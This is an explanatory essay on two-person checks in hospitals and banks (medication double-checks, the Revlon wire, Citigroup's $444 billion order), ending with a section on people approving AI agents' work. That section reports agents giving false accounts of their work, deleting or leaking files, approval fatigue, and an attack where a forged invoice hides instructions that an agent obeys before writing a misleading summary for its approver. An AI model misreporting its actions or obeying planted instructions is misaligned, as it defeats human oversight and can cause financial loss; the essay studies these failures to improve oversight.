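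That conclusion is stronger than the data support. Only 231 of the 3,563 doses lacked a complete double check, so the comparison group was small, and the confidence interval runs from a one-third drop in the odds of an error to a one-fifth rise. Nurses may also have skipped the check mainly on doses they thought were easy, which would hide a benefit. The researchers adjusted for 13 characteristics of the patients, nurses and circumstances, but not for everything a nurse noticed about a dose. Still, if second reviewers had caught nine errors in ten, as in the earlier calculation, the study would have shown a clear benefit.

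The error rates look alarming partly because the study defined errors broadly. The reviewer counted any departure, except in timing, from the prescriber's order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, and one dose could contain several errors. Some of these may have been ordinary practice on the ward. If everyone there injects a certain drug faster than the manufacturer advises, the second nurse shares the misreading and will not object. The study did not test this, but it is one possible reason 3,332 double checks achieved so little.

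### The optional checks that seemed to help

The result that favours double-checking comes from drugs that one nurse could give alone, such as creams, vitamins and oral antibiotics. When nurses chose to ask for a second check on these drugs, errors were less likely and potentially less severe. Most of the difference was in wrong doses, which occurred 17 times per 100 administrations after a double check and 29 times without one.

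Priming alone can't explain why optional checks did better than required ones, because only seven of the 416 optional checks were independent. The researchers suggest that nurses asked for help when they were unsure. Consistent with this, nurses with less than two years' experience asked more often. A nurse with a doubt gives her colleague something specific to look for, and the colleague knows that the request is not routine.

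Nurses were also more likely to ask for an optional check when they were not multitasking, so some of the benefit may come from calmer conditions. Judging by their intervals, the gap between the odds ratios of 0.89 and 0.71 could easily be due to chance, so the study gives a reason to test whether optional checks work better than required ones but doesn't establish that they do.

### Other comparisons of one nurse with two

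*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a systematic review first published in 2019, before the Sydney results, found only 13 studies and rated three of them as good quality. Of those three, one showed a significant association between double checks and fewer errors, one showed none, and one reported only how often nurses did the checks. None of the 13 measured harm to patients. The reviewers concluded that there was insufficient evidence that two nurses make fewer errors than one.

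The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a US organisation that advises hospitals on preventing drug errors, read the same studies more favourably. Its *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them* points out that all seven studies that compared error rates found fewer errors with a double check. ISMP seems to be counting any reduction, whether or not it was statistically significant. The point is fair, because if double checks did nothing, all seven studies would favour them only about once in 128 times. But this assumes that the studies had no bias in common, and several relied on staff to report their own errors. A nurse who has just signed for a colleague's work may be less willing to report an error in it.

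*A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018), one of the better studies, tested nurses in a simulation. Of 21 pairs told to double-check, seven identified the planted errors, compared with two of 22 in the single-check group. According to ISMP, the advantage was clearer for a wrong vial than for a dose that depended on the patient's weight. This resembles the difference at a bank between seeing an extra zero and working out what a setting does. Most pairs still missed the errors, in some cases after the first nurse voiced a concern and the second wrongly reassured her or hurried her along.

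*Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* (Schwappach, Taxis and Pfeiffer, 2018) cites an older, much-cited comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses with double-checking and 2.98 with single-checking. That is 29% fewer errors, but the researchers who made the comparison doubted that so small an effect mattered clinically. The difference is 0.86 errors per 1,000 doses, so two nurses would have to check about 1,160 doses to prevent one error. In Sydney the second nurse spent an average of 6.4 minutes on each check, which would amount to about 124 hours of the second nurse's time per prevented error. An estimate from a geriatric ward is much lower, at 17 hours per 1,000 doses, but that would still be about 20 hours per prevented error. That much time would be justified to prevent a fatal overdose, but not to prevent a vitamin being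 given late.

The Sydney reviewer found over 200 times as many errors per dose as the older study. Nurses in one place are unlikely to make errors 200 times as often as nurses in another, so most of the gap must come from differences in what each study counted and how thoroughly people looked for errors.

Two other results are harder to interpret. In *Associations of person-related, environment-related and communication-related factors on medication errors*, an audit of past errors at public and private hospitals, errors were less likely to be harmful where staff had double-checked. Because the audit covered only known errors, it can't show how many the checks prevented. *Medical error in neonatal units*, a 2026 survey of 89 Italian units, found that units that double-checked the preparation of only high-alert drugs had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors, compared with units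 that double-checked every drug. But units with no double checks did not differ significantly from those that checked every drug. If the checks were responsible, units without any should have done worst. More likely, the units differ in how readily they report errors, or units with many errors introduced selective checks in response.

### How a check becomes a signature

In Sydney, compliance with the double-checking rule was 93.5% when measured by whether two nurses took part, but 1% when measured by whether they checked independently, as the policy described. Most hospitals would see only the higher figure, because their records show who signed. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 studies of why nurses do or don't follow the rule, and warn that researchers, too, often treat a documented second check as a real one.

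*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* (Sutherland, Phipps and colleagues, 2024) is based on 230 hours that Sutherland, a pharmacist, spent watching staff on three children's wards in the north of England between 2020 and 2022. Most drugs there needed an independent second check, but nurses completed very few of these checks. One nurse said that usually a colleague shows you the bottle, says it is paracetamol and that she wants 3 ml, and you say yes or no.

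The first cause was a shortage of staff and time. Each nurse had between four and eight patients and also covered for colleagues on their breaks. The rooms for preparing medicines were too small for everyone who needed them and often had no usable computer, so nurses prepared most drugs at the nurses' station, where alarms, doorbells and parents' questions interrupted them. To check independently, a second nurse had to leave her patients, find the prescription and start from the beginning. She could instead glance at the bottle, give the same signature and go back to work.

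The Sydney hospital gave about 1,800 doses a day and required double checks for 69% of them, or about 1,250. At 6.4 minutes each, the checking nurses alone spent 133 hours a day, equivalent to nearly 17 eight-hour shifts, and that excludes the time spent looking for someone to do the check. Halligan and colleagues suggest that the list of drugs needing two nurses grows because hospitals add to it after errors, such as one with intravenous fluids. Each addition looks sensible on its own but leaves less time for every other check.

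Repetition and familiarity also made the checks less thorough. A nurse on one of the English wards said of a dose she had given for three shifts, "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". She was probably right about the prescription, but somebody had drawn up a new dose that day, which Wednesday's check could not have covered. If Wednesday's check was equally brief, she was relying on whoever had checked before that. People who approve long runs of requests from AI agents are similarly tempted to check less carefully, a tendency known as approval fatigue.

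Nurses also considered some of the rules arbitrary. On one ward, a nurse could give a salbutamol inhaler without a second check, but needed a colleague to check if she attached a yellow spacer, the tube that helps a child inhale. When a rule seems pointless but a signature is compulsory, it is natural to sign without checking. Sutherland and colleagues call the resulting checks "performative at best".

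Software did not ensure that second checks took place. One of the English hospitals had a barcode system meant to enforce them, but many labels would not scan and the equipment was often in use elsewhere, so nurses overrode the system and signed by hand. In Sydney, the electronic drug chart required both nurses to log in, which took longer than signing on paper, and the odds of a double check were 28% lower with the electronic chart.

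Staff can skip most of a double check even when they know they are being assessed. In *Opioid Room of Horrors* (Hannou, Nicorici and colleagues, 2025), 86 pairs of staff at a Lausanne hospital prepared morphine for a mannequin while two assessors watched. The department required an independent double check for every opioid. The typical pair completed one of the check's seven elements. Only 29% looked at the original prescription and the drug, and 40% failed to notice that the name and birth date on the patient's wristband did not match the record.

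Hospital staff checked the dose most often, at 48%, and the route least often, at 9%. By contrast, bank checkers who passed absurd sums may have confirmed every field except the amount. Nurses learn to treat doses as dangerous, and bank checkers may have no such habit with amounts.

Most nurses still believe in the procedure. In a survey of 274 Swiss oncology nurses by Schwappach and colleagues, 94% were convinced of the benefits of double-checking as their own unit did it, though 28% called it a superficial routine in everyday practice. About 30% said that certain colleagues relied too much on the second person, but only 15% admitted doing so themselves. Staff will therefore probably tell a manager who asks that the checks are working.

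### Whether independent checks would do better

ISMP defends double checks mainly by arguing that most of the checks criticised in these studies were ones nurses performed badly. It recommends independent checks for a few especially dangerous drugs and tasks, and it opposes requiring them for every high-alert drug or every child. With fewer checks, nurses would have time to do each one properly. The laboratory results also give independent checks some support, since second inspectors who could not see the first inspector's verdicts did not reduce their effort.

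The hospital evidence can't refute this, because it contains so few independent checks. The Sydney observers saw 43 in 5,140 doses, too few to analyse separately. ISMP does cite two good studies as showing that independent checks reduce errors: the simulation by Douglass and colleagues and an observational study of 1,058 doses in Finland. In the Finnish study, the odds of an error were 56% lower with a double check. But the Sydney researchers say the study did not define double-checking, so the Finnish nurses may also have been doing primed checks.

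Hospitals have asked for independent checks and seldom got them, which is a harder problem for ISMP. The Sydney nurses had a clear policy and knew they were being observed, which should have improved their compliance. The 1% figure for independent checks may be a little low, since a single hint made a check count as primed. *Paediatric nurses' adherence to the double-checking process during medication administration* (Alsulami, Choonara and Conroy, 2014) found that 30% of checks were independent in another children's hospital. In England, 63% of the policies that Halligan and colleagues read required independence, but only 26% explained how to achieve it or why it mattered. One safety officer in the same research said that nurses ask "can you check this morphine?" when they should ask "what is this?"

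Requiring fewer double checks is probably necessary to make them independent, but it doesn't seem to be enough. ISMP can reply that Sydney required far too many checks for anyone to do them well, and that may be right. But in the Lausanne exercise, staff had only one dose to prepare, and they still left out most of the steps. The drug was an opioid, just the sort for which ISMP would reserve a double check. The exercise was a simulation. Doctors, who may seldom do this job, made up 24 of the 86 pairs, but the nurses and healthcare assistants did not do significantly better.

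Some British researchers have reached the opposite conclusion to ISMP's. *Safe Administration of Medicines Intervention (SAM-I)* (Fylan, Lawton and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to remove routine double checks from six hospital services and train nurses to do one careful check alone. This feasibility study is meant to prepare for a randomised trial, so it won't establish whether the change makes patients safer.

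### A drug dose and a payment

Hospital error rates do not apply to banks. Errors were common in Sydney, so a nurse who checked properly had a good chance of finding one. Wrong payments are presumably much rarer, so the prevalence effect should be stronger at a bank. The hospital also spread its 1,250 daily checks over many nurses, while the German bank clerk checked hundreds of slips alone.

She could only glance at each slip, whereas the Sydney nurses took over six minutes per check, though they presumably spent some of that time waiting while a colleague drew up the drug. The comparison still suggests that giving a bank's approver more time would not help much if he spent it looking at the form the maker had already completed.

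A nurse can check the original order more easily than a payment approver can. The vial, the chart and the patient's wristband are separate pieces of evidence, usually within reach, and she can compare them without asking her colleague's opinion. A payment approver often has to ask for the original instruction. Most of the Lausanne pairs did not look at a prescription that was in the room with them, so few approvers are likely to request an instruction they don't have.

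Banks learn of their errors more easily than hospitals do. Reconciliation can reveal a wrong payment by the next morning, as it did in the Revlon case. An estimated 72% of medication errors in England do no harm, so a nurse who misses one will usually never find out. The Sydney researchers needed seven trained observers and a review of the charts to find the nurses' errors.

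## Which changes to the approval step catch more errors

Telling reviewers to check more carefully is unlikely to catch many more errors. When hospitals asked nurses for independent checks, the nurses mostly just signed, and the three Citibank reviewers would probably have approved the Revlon payment even if they had studied the form for longer. A bank can catch more errors by changing what the second person has to do, or by having software do part of the check.

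### Typing the amount again

In blind re-entry, the checker types the amount from the original instruction without seeing what the maker entered. The software compares the two figures and stops the payment if they differ.

The best evidence comes from a psychology experiment on typing errors in research data. In *Preventing human error*, Barchard and Pace (2011) randomly assigned 195 undergraduates to enter 30 data sheets each, using one of three methods. Some entered the data once, some also checked it by eye, and the rest entered it twice. Visual checking left about 31 times as many errors as double entry (2,958% more) and was not significantly better than entering the data once.

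The ratio is so large partly because double entry left so few errors. The students also seem to have checked their own typing, which a bank's checker does not do. Barchard, Freeman and colleagues (2019) tested a task closer to a checker's job in *Comparing the Accuracy and Speed of Four Data-Checking Methods*. They planted errors in 20 data sheets and asked 412 undergraduates to find and correct them. Double entry was again much more accurate than visual checking, though substantially slower. It also beat reading the data aloud, which students often did better alone than with a partner.

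Re-entry probably works because the checker no longer has to search for errors. A checker who compares two numbers by eye is looking for a rare difference, and people who look for rare things become reluctant to report them. When he retypes the amount instead, he has to read the figure, and the software that compares the entries is as likely to flag the thousandth mismatch as the first.

Double entry is weakest when someone has to resolve a mismatch. Whenever students using double entry left an error in the 2019 experiment, they had made the two entries match each other, sometimes by adding a new mistake. A checker at a bank could easily do the same by assuming he mistyped and changing his figure to match the maker's. Barchard and colleagues suggest having a new person resolve mismatches. The systematic review *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* describes some clinical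 researchers already doing this, with two people entering data independently and a third resolving the discrepancies.

Resolving mismatches between amounts typed separately by the maker and the checker would be a better job for a bank's approver than reading finished forms. Suppose the maker and the checker each mistype one amount in 1,000. In a million payments, their amounts would differ about 2,000 times, and the maker's would be wrong in roughly half of those cases. The approver would therefore find a maker's error in about half the payments reviewed, compared with one in 10,000 in the earlier example.

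IBM's help page *Retyping values in a message* describes software in which a second user must retype certain fields before a message can proceed. The last person to modify or authorise the message cannot do the retyping. Read literally, that rule lets a maker retype her own amount if a colleague has since changed something else. FedLine's in-between setting left the same gap. CLN, a publication for clinical laboratories, recommends that staff consider double entry for data they must log by hand.

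Re-entry does not catch an error when both employees misread the task in the same way. If a second Citibank employee had set up the Revlon payment from scratch, he would have put the wash account in the PRINCIPAL field and left the other two fields alone, and the two entries would have matched. Re-entry also fails if the instruction is wrong, or if the checker retypes a number without its unit. The Bithumb employee entered the right number, 2,000, but with the wrong unit, and a colleague who retyped only the number would also have entered 2,000.

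### The 711 warnings on a $444 billion order

A trader at Citigroup's London broker-dealer made that last kind of error on 2 May 2022, a UK bank holiday. The trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares but typed 58 million into the quantity field instead of the value field. The software treated this as 58 million units of a share index, each worth about $7,684, and built an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

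Two British regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), fined the firm a total of about £62 million. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) describe the order almost click by click. Neither mentions a second person approving it, so the case shows how one person responded to warnings, a confirmation and hard limits on the same transaction, but not how a checker would have responded.

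The trader checked the size of the order in only one field, which normally showed the quantity multiplied by the index price. Because the price feed was down, the software used a price of minus 1 and displayed −58,000,000, which was the number the trader expected apart from the sign. Other fields on the screen showed the true total.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader could cancel everything or click "Override soft warnings", and chose to override without reading the whole list. One warning was about the value of the entire order, which exceeded a $100 million threshold. According to the PRA, the trader would have had to scroll to the bottom to find this warning, which showed no figure because of the missing price data.

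The FCA blamed poor design for letting the trader override the alert without scrolling through it. Compulsory scrolling seems a weak remedy, because reading 711 warnings at three seconds each would take over half an hour, and even the most important one didn't show how large the order was. A single line with the total would have been more useful.

After the override, a box headed "Final Trade Confirmation" showed the trader that the remaining orders were worth about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times the intended amount, and the trader clicked "OK".

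### Why the hard limits stopped only part of it

By then, hard limits that the trader could not override had removed $248 billion from the order. They blocked the sale of more than $2 billion, or more than 200 million shares, in any one company. The rest of the order went to a trading algorithm.

| Stage | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Order as entered | $444 billion |
| Blocked by the hard limits | $248 billion |
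| Sent to the trading algorithm | $196 billion |
| Rejected on arrival | $7 billion |
| Suspended by other automatic controls during trading | $163 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled | $1.4 billion |

The hard limits let $196 billion through because they applied to each company's shares separately. The 291 orders that passed averaged about $670 million, well under $2 billion. Citigroup's New York desk had a hard limit on the whole order, introduced in 2013 and set at $4 billion by 2022, but nobody had extended it to London. The FCA concluded that such a limit would have stopped the whole order. Citigroup added one in London 11 days after the error.

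A bank could make the same mistake by limiting the size of each payment but not the total. Citibank sent about $902 million to 315 Revlon lenders, an average of less than $3 million each. A limit of, say, $100 million on each wire might not have stopped any of these payments, but the same limit on the total would have stopped them all.

Even a limit on the total catches only very large errors. Under a $4 billion limit, the London desk could still sell almost 70 times what the trader intended. Hard limits cap the damage, but errors below the limit need another control.

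### Comparing the total with something

The $196 billion confirmation casts doubt on whether Citibank could have prevented the Revlon payment by displaying the total about to leave the bank. A person who has just dismissed a long list of warnings may dismiss the next box too. Displaying the total would still have been better than the stop sign, which applied equally well to a correct payment.

Approvers may not look at the details. According to the help page for CitiDirect, Citi's online payment platform, approvers can select several payments for authorisation, and opening the full details is a separate step. An approver who skips that step sees only the summary list.

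Approvers have less to work out when they see a payment compared with the amount it should match than when they see only the total. Revlon had sent Citibank about $7.8 million for its lenders, and Citibank was about to send them $902 million. Software that compared the two figures could have held the wires until someone explained the difference. It would have to add up the money actually leaving the bank, because anyone who worked out the total from the form would have relied on the same false rule about the PRINCIPAL field.

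This comparison suits a bank that passes on other people's money, because what comes in should roughly equal what goes out. The machinery company's payment to its supplier has no matching receipt, so the bank could instead compare the amount with what the company usually pays that supplier. A payment of $2.4 million would stand out if no earlier one had exceeded $300,000. But genuine one-off payments would stand out too. A Citibank employee who saw a flag on an unusually large Revlon payment could have attributed its size to the roll-up.

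The recommendations for both comparisons are based on the figures in these cases, not on a trial. The case for the cash comparison is stronger because it would have worked even if nobody had noticed anything wrong.

### Feedback and planted errors

In the Berlin experiments, people who expected individual feedback did not loaf. A bank could tell each checker every month which errors they had caught and which they had passed. This would take little effort, but wrong payments are so rare that most checkers would have almost nothing to learn from. Feedback also can't correct a false belief that hasn't yet caused a loss, and the Revlon team's belief apparently hadn't caused one before the mistaken payment.

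A bank could estimate what share of errors its checkers catch by planting wrong payments in their queue. A supervisor adds the payments, and the software removes them before release whether or not anyone objects. If the bank plants 100 and a checker catches 90, that checker's true catch rate for errors of that kind is probably between about 82% and 95%. The bank can't calculate this rate from real payments, because nobody knows how many errors the checkers missed.

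A planted error can also expose a rule that all the checkers misread, if the person who plants it knows the correct reading. Suppose someone at Citibank had read the manual and put a test payment in the queue with only the PRINCIPAL field set. Ravi, Raj and Fratta would presumably all have approved it, and the bank would have discovered the problem without losing any money. But it is hard to think of the right test, and a bank that plants only payments with extra zeros will learn only how well its checkers catch that kind of error.

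There is little evidence that planted errors make people more vigilant, and the breast-screening experiment with extra test images did not strengthen it. Planted errors are easier to justify as a way to measure checkers than as a way to improve them.

A bank can test its software in the same way. Outside reviewers of the 2022 error found that Citigroup had tested its trading systems one at a time, without following a trade through all of them. The PRA thought an end-to-end test could have revealed gaps in the controls. Entering an implausibly large order in a test system might have shown that London had no limit on the total.

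### Delayed release and same-day reconciliation

The trader found the $444 billion error by accident. At 9:07, eleven minutes after placing the order, the trader opened a risk report to check that a junior colleague had booked the client's trade.

Because the client had sold to Citigroup, the report should have shown a position of about $1.1 billion that would gain if shares rose. Instead, it showed a fast-growing $800 million bet against European shares. The trader went back to the order, saw the mistake and cancelled the order at 9:10.

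The teams that monitored trading did worse. One was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not escalate 284 alerts about oversized orders while its staff phoned colleagues and read newswires to find out why the market was falling. Another team's software filtered out 226 of 234 notices of suspended orders, and that team sent its first email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled.

As in the Revlon case, the person who had let the error through found it by comparing the actual result with the intended one. But the trader could still prevent most of the damage, because the algorithm was spreading the sales over the whole day. More than $23 billion of orders that no control had suspended was still unsold. Citigroup lost $48 million, a small part of what an immediate sale could have cost.

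The slow algorithm unintentionally acted as a delayed release. A wire has no such delay, so reconciliation can prevent a loss only if the bank does it before the payment goes out. Reconciling an hour after release only helps the bank ask for its money back sooner.

A delay is also useless unless someone uses it to run a new check. If Citibank had held the Revlon wires overnight and Fratta had looked at the form again in the morning, he would probably have approved it again. But if the bank had also produced its payment confirmations before releasing the wires, someone could have compared them with the interest statements it had already sent the lenders.

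### One payment, two ways of getting it wrong

Suppose a bank owes a group of lenders $7.8 million in interest but is about to send them roughly $900 million. The maker may have copied the loan balance from the line below the interest. Or, as at Citibank, the form may show the intended figures while the settings send the principal out of the bank.

| Change | Wrong amount copied | Wrong settings | Basis for the judgement |
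| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blind re-entry of the amount | Stops it, unless the checker copies the same line | Does not stop it | Two experiments with students |
| Warning that the user can dismiss | Might stop it | Did not stop it | Revlon and the 2022 order |
| Confirmation showing the total leaving | Might stop it | Might stop it | A similar box failed in 2022 |
| Hard limit of $100 million on the total | Stops it | Stops it | FCA's finding on the 2022 order |
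| Block if more goes out than came in | Stops it | Stops it | Reasoning from the Revlon figures |
| Flag if the amount is unusual for the client | Probably stops it | Staff might explain it away | Reasoning only |
| Individual feedback | Makes a catch likelier | Does not help | Experiments on loafing |
| Planted errors | Might make a catch likelier | Helps if an earlier test covered the settings | Little evidence of greater vigilance |
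| Delayed release | Helps only with another check | Helps only with another check | The slow algorithm in 2022 |
| Reconciliation after release | Finds it too late to stop it | Finds it too late to stop it | Revlon and the $81 trillion credit |

Only the hard limit and the cash comparison reliably stop both versions, and neither requires a reviewer to understand the software. If the maker had added a zero and entered $78 million, the $100 million limit would have let the payment through, but blind re-entry and the cash comparison would have caught it.

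### False alarms, blocked payments and the price of waiting

Hard limits sometimes block legitimate transactions, and the workaround can be costly. The PRA reports that in May 2018 a client of the same Citigroup firm wanted to move about 3.5 million shares from another bank. This required a purchase and a matching sale at the closing price, and the exchange rejected both because they exceeded its limit of €20 million per order. Citigroup's staff saw only the rejected purchase, split it in two and entered the first part before the market closed. With no sale to balance it, the purchase pushed up the price, and the firm lost $2.7 million.

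A bank needs a planned way to release genuine large payments that a limit blocks. Someone outside the team handling the payment could approve an exception for that payment alone, after seeing the original instruction and the matching receipt. A limit tied to the cash received would need fewer exceptions than a fixed one. If Revlon really had repaid its loan, for example, Citibank would have received $894 million to cover the payment, which would have put it within the limit.

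The exception should be temporary. Citigroup relaxed one of its automatic trading controls in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and did not review it until after the error two years later. In another system, traders changed a limit about 985 times in 14 months without the required approval, which they did not know they needed. Only 31 of those changes raised the limit, but it was not a hard limit because traders could change it at will.

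People do ignore alerts when most are false, which is a reason to have fewer alerts. Suppose 1,000 of a million payments are wrong, and a warning appears on 90% of those and 5% of the correct ones. It will appear almost 51,000 times, but only about one in 56 of the flagged payments will be wrong, so staff who always dismiss it will nearly always be right. In November 2020, a Citigroup trader closed a pop-up that pointed to a real problem, and explained that traders often saw it because of issues with market data and price limits.

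Banks can find their useless warnings by recording how often staff override each one and how often the override turns out to be a mistake. Citigroup's internal auditors reported in August 2020 that nobody was monitoring overrides in the system that later produced the 711 warnings. Banks could remove the warnings that are almost never right and turn the few that matter into hard limits.

Re-entry takes time, and delay costs money. If retyping an amount takes ten seconds, a million payments need about 2,800 hours of work a year. At an interest rate of 5%, holding $7.8 million overnight costs about $1,100, and holding $900 million costs about $123,000. A missed deadline can cost far more, for instance if it puts a borrower in default. These figures make it hard to justify holding every payment, but a bank could hold only those that exceed the cash it has received for them.

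## What happens when a person approves an AI agent's work

A bank could give the maker's job to an AI agent, a system that carries out a task by taking actions in software. For the machinery company's wire, the agent would read the payment order, fill in the form and send it to an employee for approval. The employee would still be the checker, but the agent would work in seconds, describe every step fluently and produce far more payments than one person could read.

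Recent studies have looked at people approving an AI agent's computer code, web research and commands that change files. These tasks differ from payments, but in the experiments the researchers knew which of the agent's results were wrong, so they could count the errors that people missed.

### Hidden defects in an agent's code

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (*Looks Fine to Me*, 2026) asked 36 people who knew the programming language Python to build six small functions with a coding agent. The agent wrote its code to a file, where participants could read it, change it, run it on their own examples or ask the agent to correct it. They had to pass an automatic check before submitting each function. The instructions warned that this check covered only basic functionality and did not guarantee that the code met every requirement.

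Each participant had six tasks. The agent's code was right in two of them. In another two it failed the check, and a comment pointed to the fault. In the last two the code was wrong but passed the check. One of these tasks was to add up a member's charges and subtract any refunds, but the agent's code ignored the refunds. Anyone who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen that the balance was not zero.

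Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects with a usable result, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were almost as confident after missing a defect as after fixing one (4.12 against 4.30 in the first half of the session).

| How the review ended | Tasks |
| --- | --- |
| Ran only the compulsory check | 6 |
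| Made general checks that did not expose the defect | 23 |
| Tested for a different, plausible fault | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not manage to fix it | 4 |
| Fixed it after testing a relevant requirement | 26 |
| Fixed it in another way | 2 |

**In 28 of the 43 failures, people made extra checks that did not expose the defect.** Some reran the example that came with the task, and others asked the agent to review its own work. A manager reading a log of these checks might well have thought the people were diligent.

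An employee approving an agent's payment could easily reopen the form, confirm that every field is filled in and ask the agent whether the amount is correct, without discovering that the company had already paid the invoice. To discover that, she would have to think of the possibility and check the supplier's account.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. This doesn't show that more time would have helped them find the defects they missed, because the longer times included fixing the defects they found. Asking people how thoroughly they had checked was somewhat more useful than asking how confident they were. Of the 16 people who fixed one hidden defect and missed the other, most said they had been more thorough on the one they fixed.

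Programming skill mattered more than experience with agents. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often used agents did no better than people who seldom did. For payments, this suggests choosing approvers who know the payment system well, even if they have little practice with AI.

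The defects also differed in difficulty, with participants fixing 75% of the refund errors but only 8% of the errors in the hardest task. If an agent's errors were split evenly between these two kinds, one reviewer would catch about 42% of them. Two reviewers would catch about 55%, even if neither influenced the other. Squaring the average miss rate would put the figure at 66%, which is too high because both reviewers would miss most of the hard errors.

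Participants fixed 28% of the hidden defects in the first three tasks, then saw how their solutions had done and fixed 51% in the second half. They made extra checks about as often, but aimed them better and understood the results better. This is mildly encouraging for a bank that plants errors in its checkers' queue and tells them what they missed. However, every participant received the feedback, so practice may explain some of the gain. One participant said that failing a task had made them suspect a trap. A third of the tasks did hide a defect, and the prevalence effect would make rarer errors harder to catch.

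Seeing a task fail the check seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a failed task, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues call this result suggestive because the second group had only six people.

There is another reason to doubt the size of the drop. People who had not yet encountered a visible failure in that half of the session fixed 14 of 36 hidden defects. If the failure made people alert and the effect then wore off, their success rate should have returned to about 39%, not fallen to 9%. The difference remained after adjusting for task difficulty, but the six people may have been weaker programmers or unlucky. The published totals also leave one fixed defect unassigned. If it belonged to that group, the group's result would be 2 of 11 instead of 1 of 11.

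### Clearer displays of what the agent did

If people fail to find errors because the evidence is hard to read, a better screen should help. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies that tested this with Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. Most of the researchers worked at Microsoft. Each study had 12 participants from a large technology company, and eight people took part in both of the first two.

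In the first study, participants gave the agent tasks and reviewed what it did. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of those three worked out the right answer.

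The agent's log listed its steps with explanations, summaries and screenshots, and participants found it long and repetitive. The log could also be wrong. One participant read that the agent had added three items to a restaurant order and believed it, although the browser showed only two.

In the second study, the researchers tested three shorter displays of finished work. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognized the error in 9 of 23 cases with a flowchart of its steps, 12 of 23 with a written summary linked to screenshots, and 15 of 23 with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. Each display came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. People who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable.

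The third study compared the original display with a new one built around the checklist. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with each display, and half of the answers were wrong.

| | Original display | New display |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Average time to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

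People found errors faster with the new display, but they made only two more correct judgements. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, and that the gain came from rejecting two fewer correct answers. With the new display, they were also more confident in the wrong answers they accepted. The differences in time and confidence are uncertain because there were so few participants.

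The researchers based the checklist on the agent's own account, so it could not expose some errors. If the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the checklist showed a green tick beside that requirement. The new display therefore made a primed check quicker but no more independent. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest these ticks may have contributed to the false confidence. They also note that many participants repeated the task themselves in a browser, which may have reduced the difference between the displays.

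A bank's approval panel might show a tick beside "Amount matches invoice". If the agent fills in the panel, the tick shows only what the agent concluded. Separate software that reads the invoice total and the amount about to leave the account would give the approver new evidence.

### Approval fatigue and requests that explain too little

Many coding agents ask for permission before they run a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reports that a person may face hundreds of these requests in one session. This can cause approval fatigue, and some people turn the requests off by using "YOLO mode" (short for "you only live once").

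Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, about agents that had deleted, overwritten or leaked files, or that could be made to do so. In 105 of the reports, they counted the user's review as one of the causes. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the agent asked, but its request did not explain what the command would do. Six reports had both problems.

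In the 80 cases, people removed the approval step, so the cases are not evidence about people who read a request and overlooked something. Zhong and colleagues blame fatigue, since people who kept the step would have had to answer hundreds of prompts. Fatigue is probably the reason for many of them, but some may have wanted to leave the agent running while they did something else.

The 290 reports, like the published payment errors, cannot show what share of mistakes reviewers stop. They also omit the many sessions in which automatic approval caused no trouble.

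The 31 uninformative requests would be a problem even for a well-rested reviewer. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the approval covers whatever instructions the file contains. Like Citibank's stop sign, the request omits the information a reviewer needs, so even a careful person who rereads it can't tell a harmless file from a harmful one.

The AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity both told a US government consultation that users come to approve agents' actions without scrutiny, according to a report on managing the risks of agents that accompanies the Singapore Consensus on AI safety research (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). In Anthropic's measurements, experienced users let agents proceed automatically more often, but also interrupted them more often. These users seem to watch for trouble instead of approving each step. This saves time, but someone who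 is only watching may interrupt too late to stop a payment that is final within seconds.

An agent can easily prepare payments faster than a person can check them, so workload would be a serious problem for a bank. If an agent prepared 2,000 payments a day and one person approved them all, she would have about 14 seconds for each in an eight-hour day without breaks. That is more than the German clerk spent on each slip, but hardly enough to open an invoice and compare it with the form.

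Slowing the agent to the approver's pace would give up much of the saving. *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, a Business Times article by a software company executive, cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of one bank's customer-service agent. The figure is second-hand and isn't about payments, but it shows why managers may want approvers to work faster.

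An attacker could also exploit a tired approver. Bengio and colleagues cite work in which Google DeepMind researchers anticipate attacks that cause approval fatigue or show the reviewer a harmless-looking summary. A criminal might hide instructions to the agent in a forged invoice. If the agent obeyed them and then wrote the summary that the approver read, the same forged invoice would mislead both the maker and the checker.

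### Four explanations for failed payment checks

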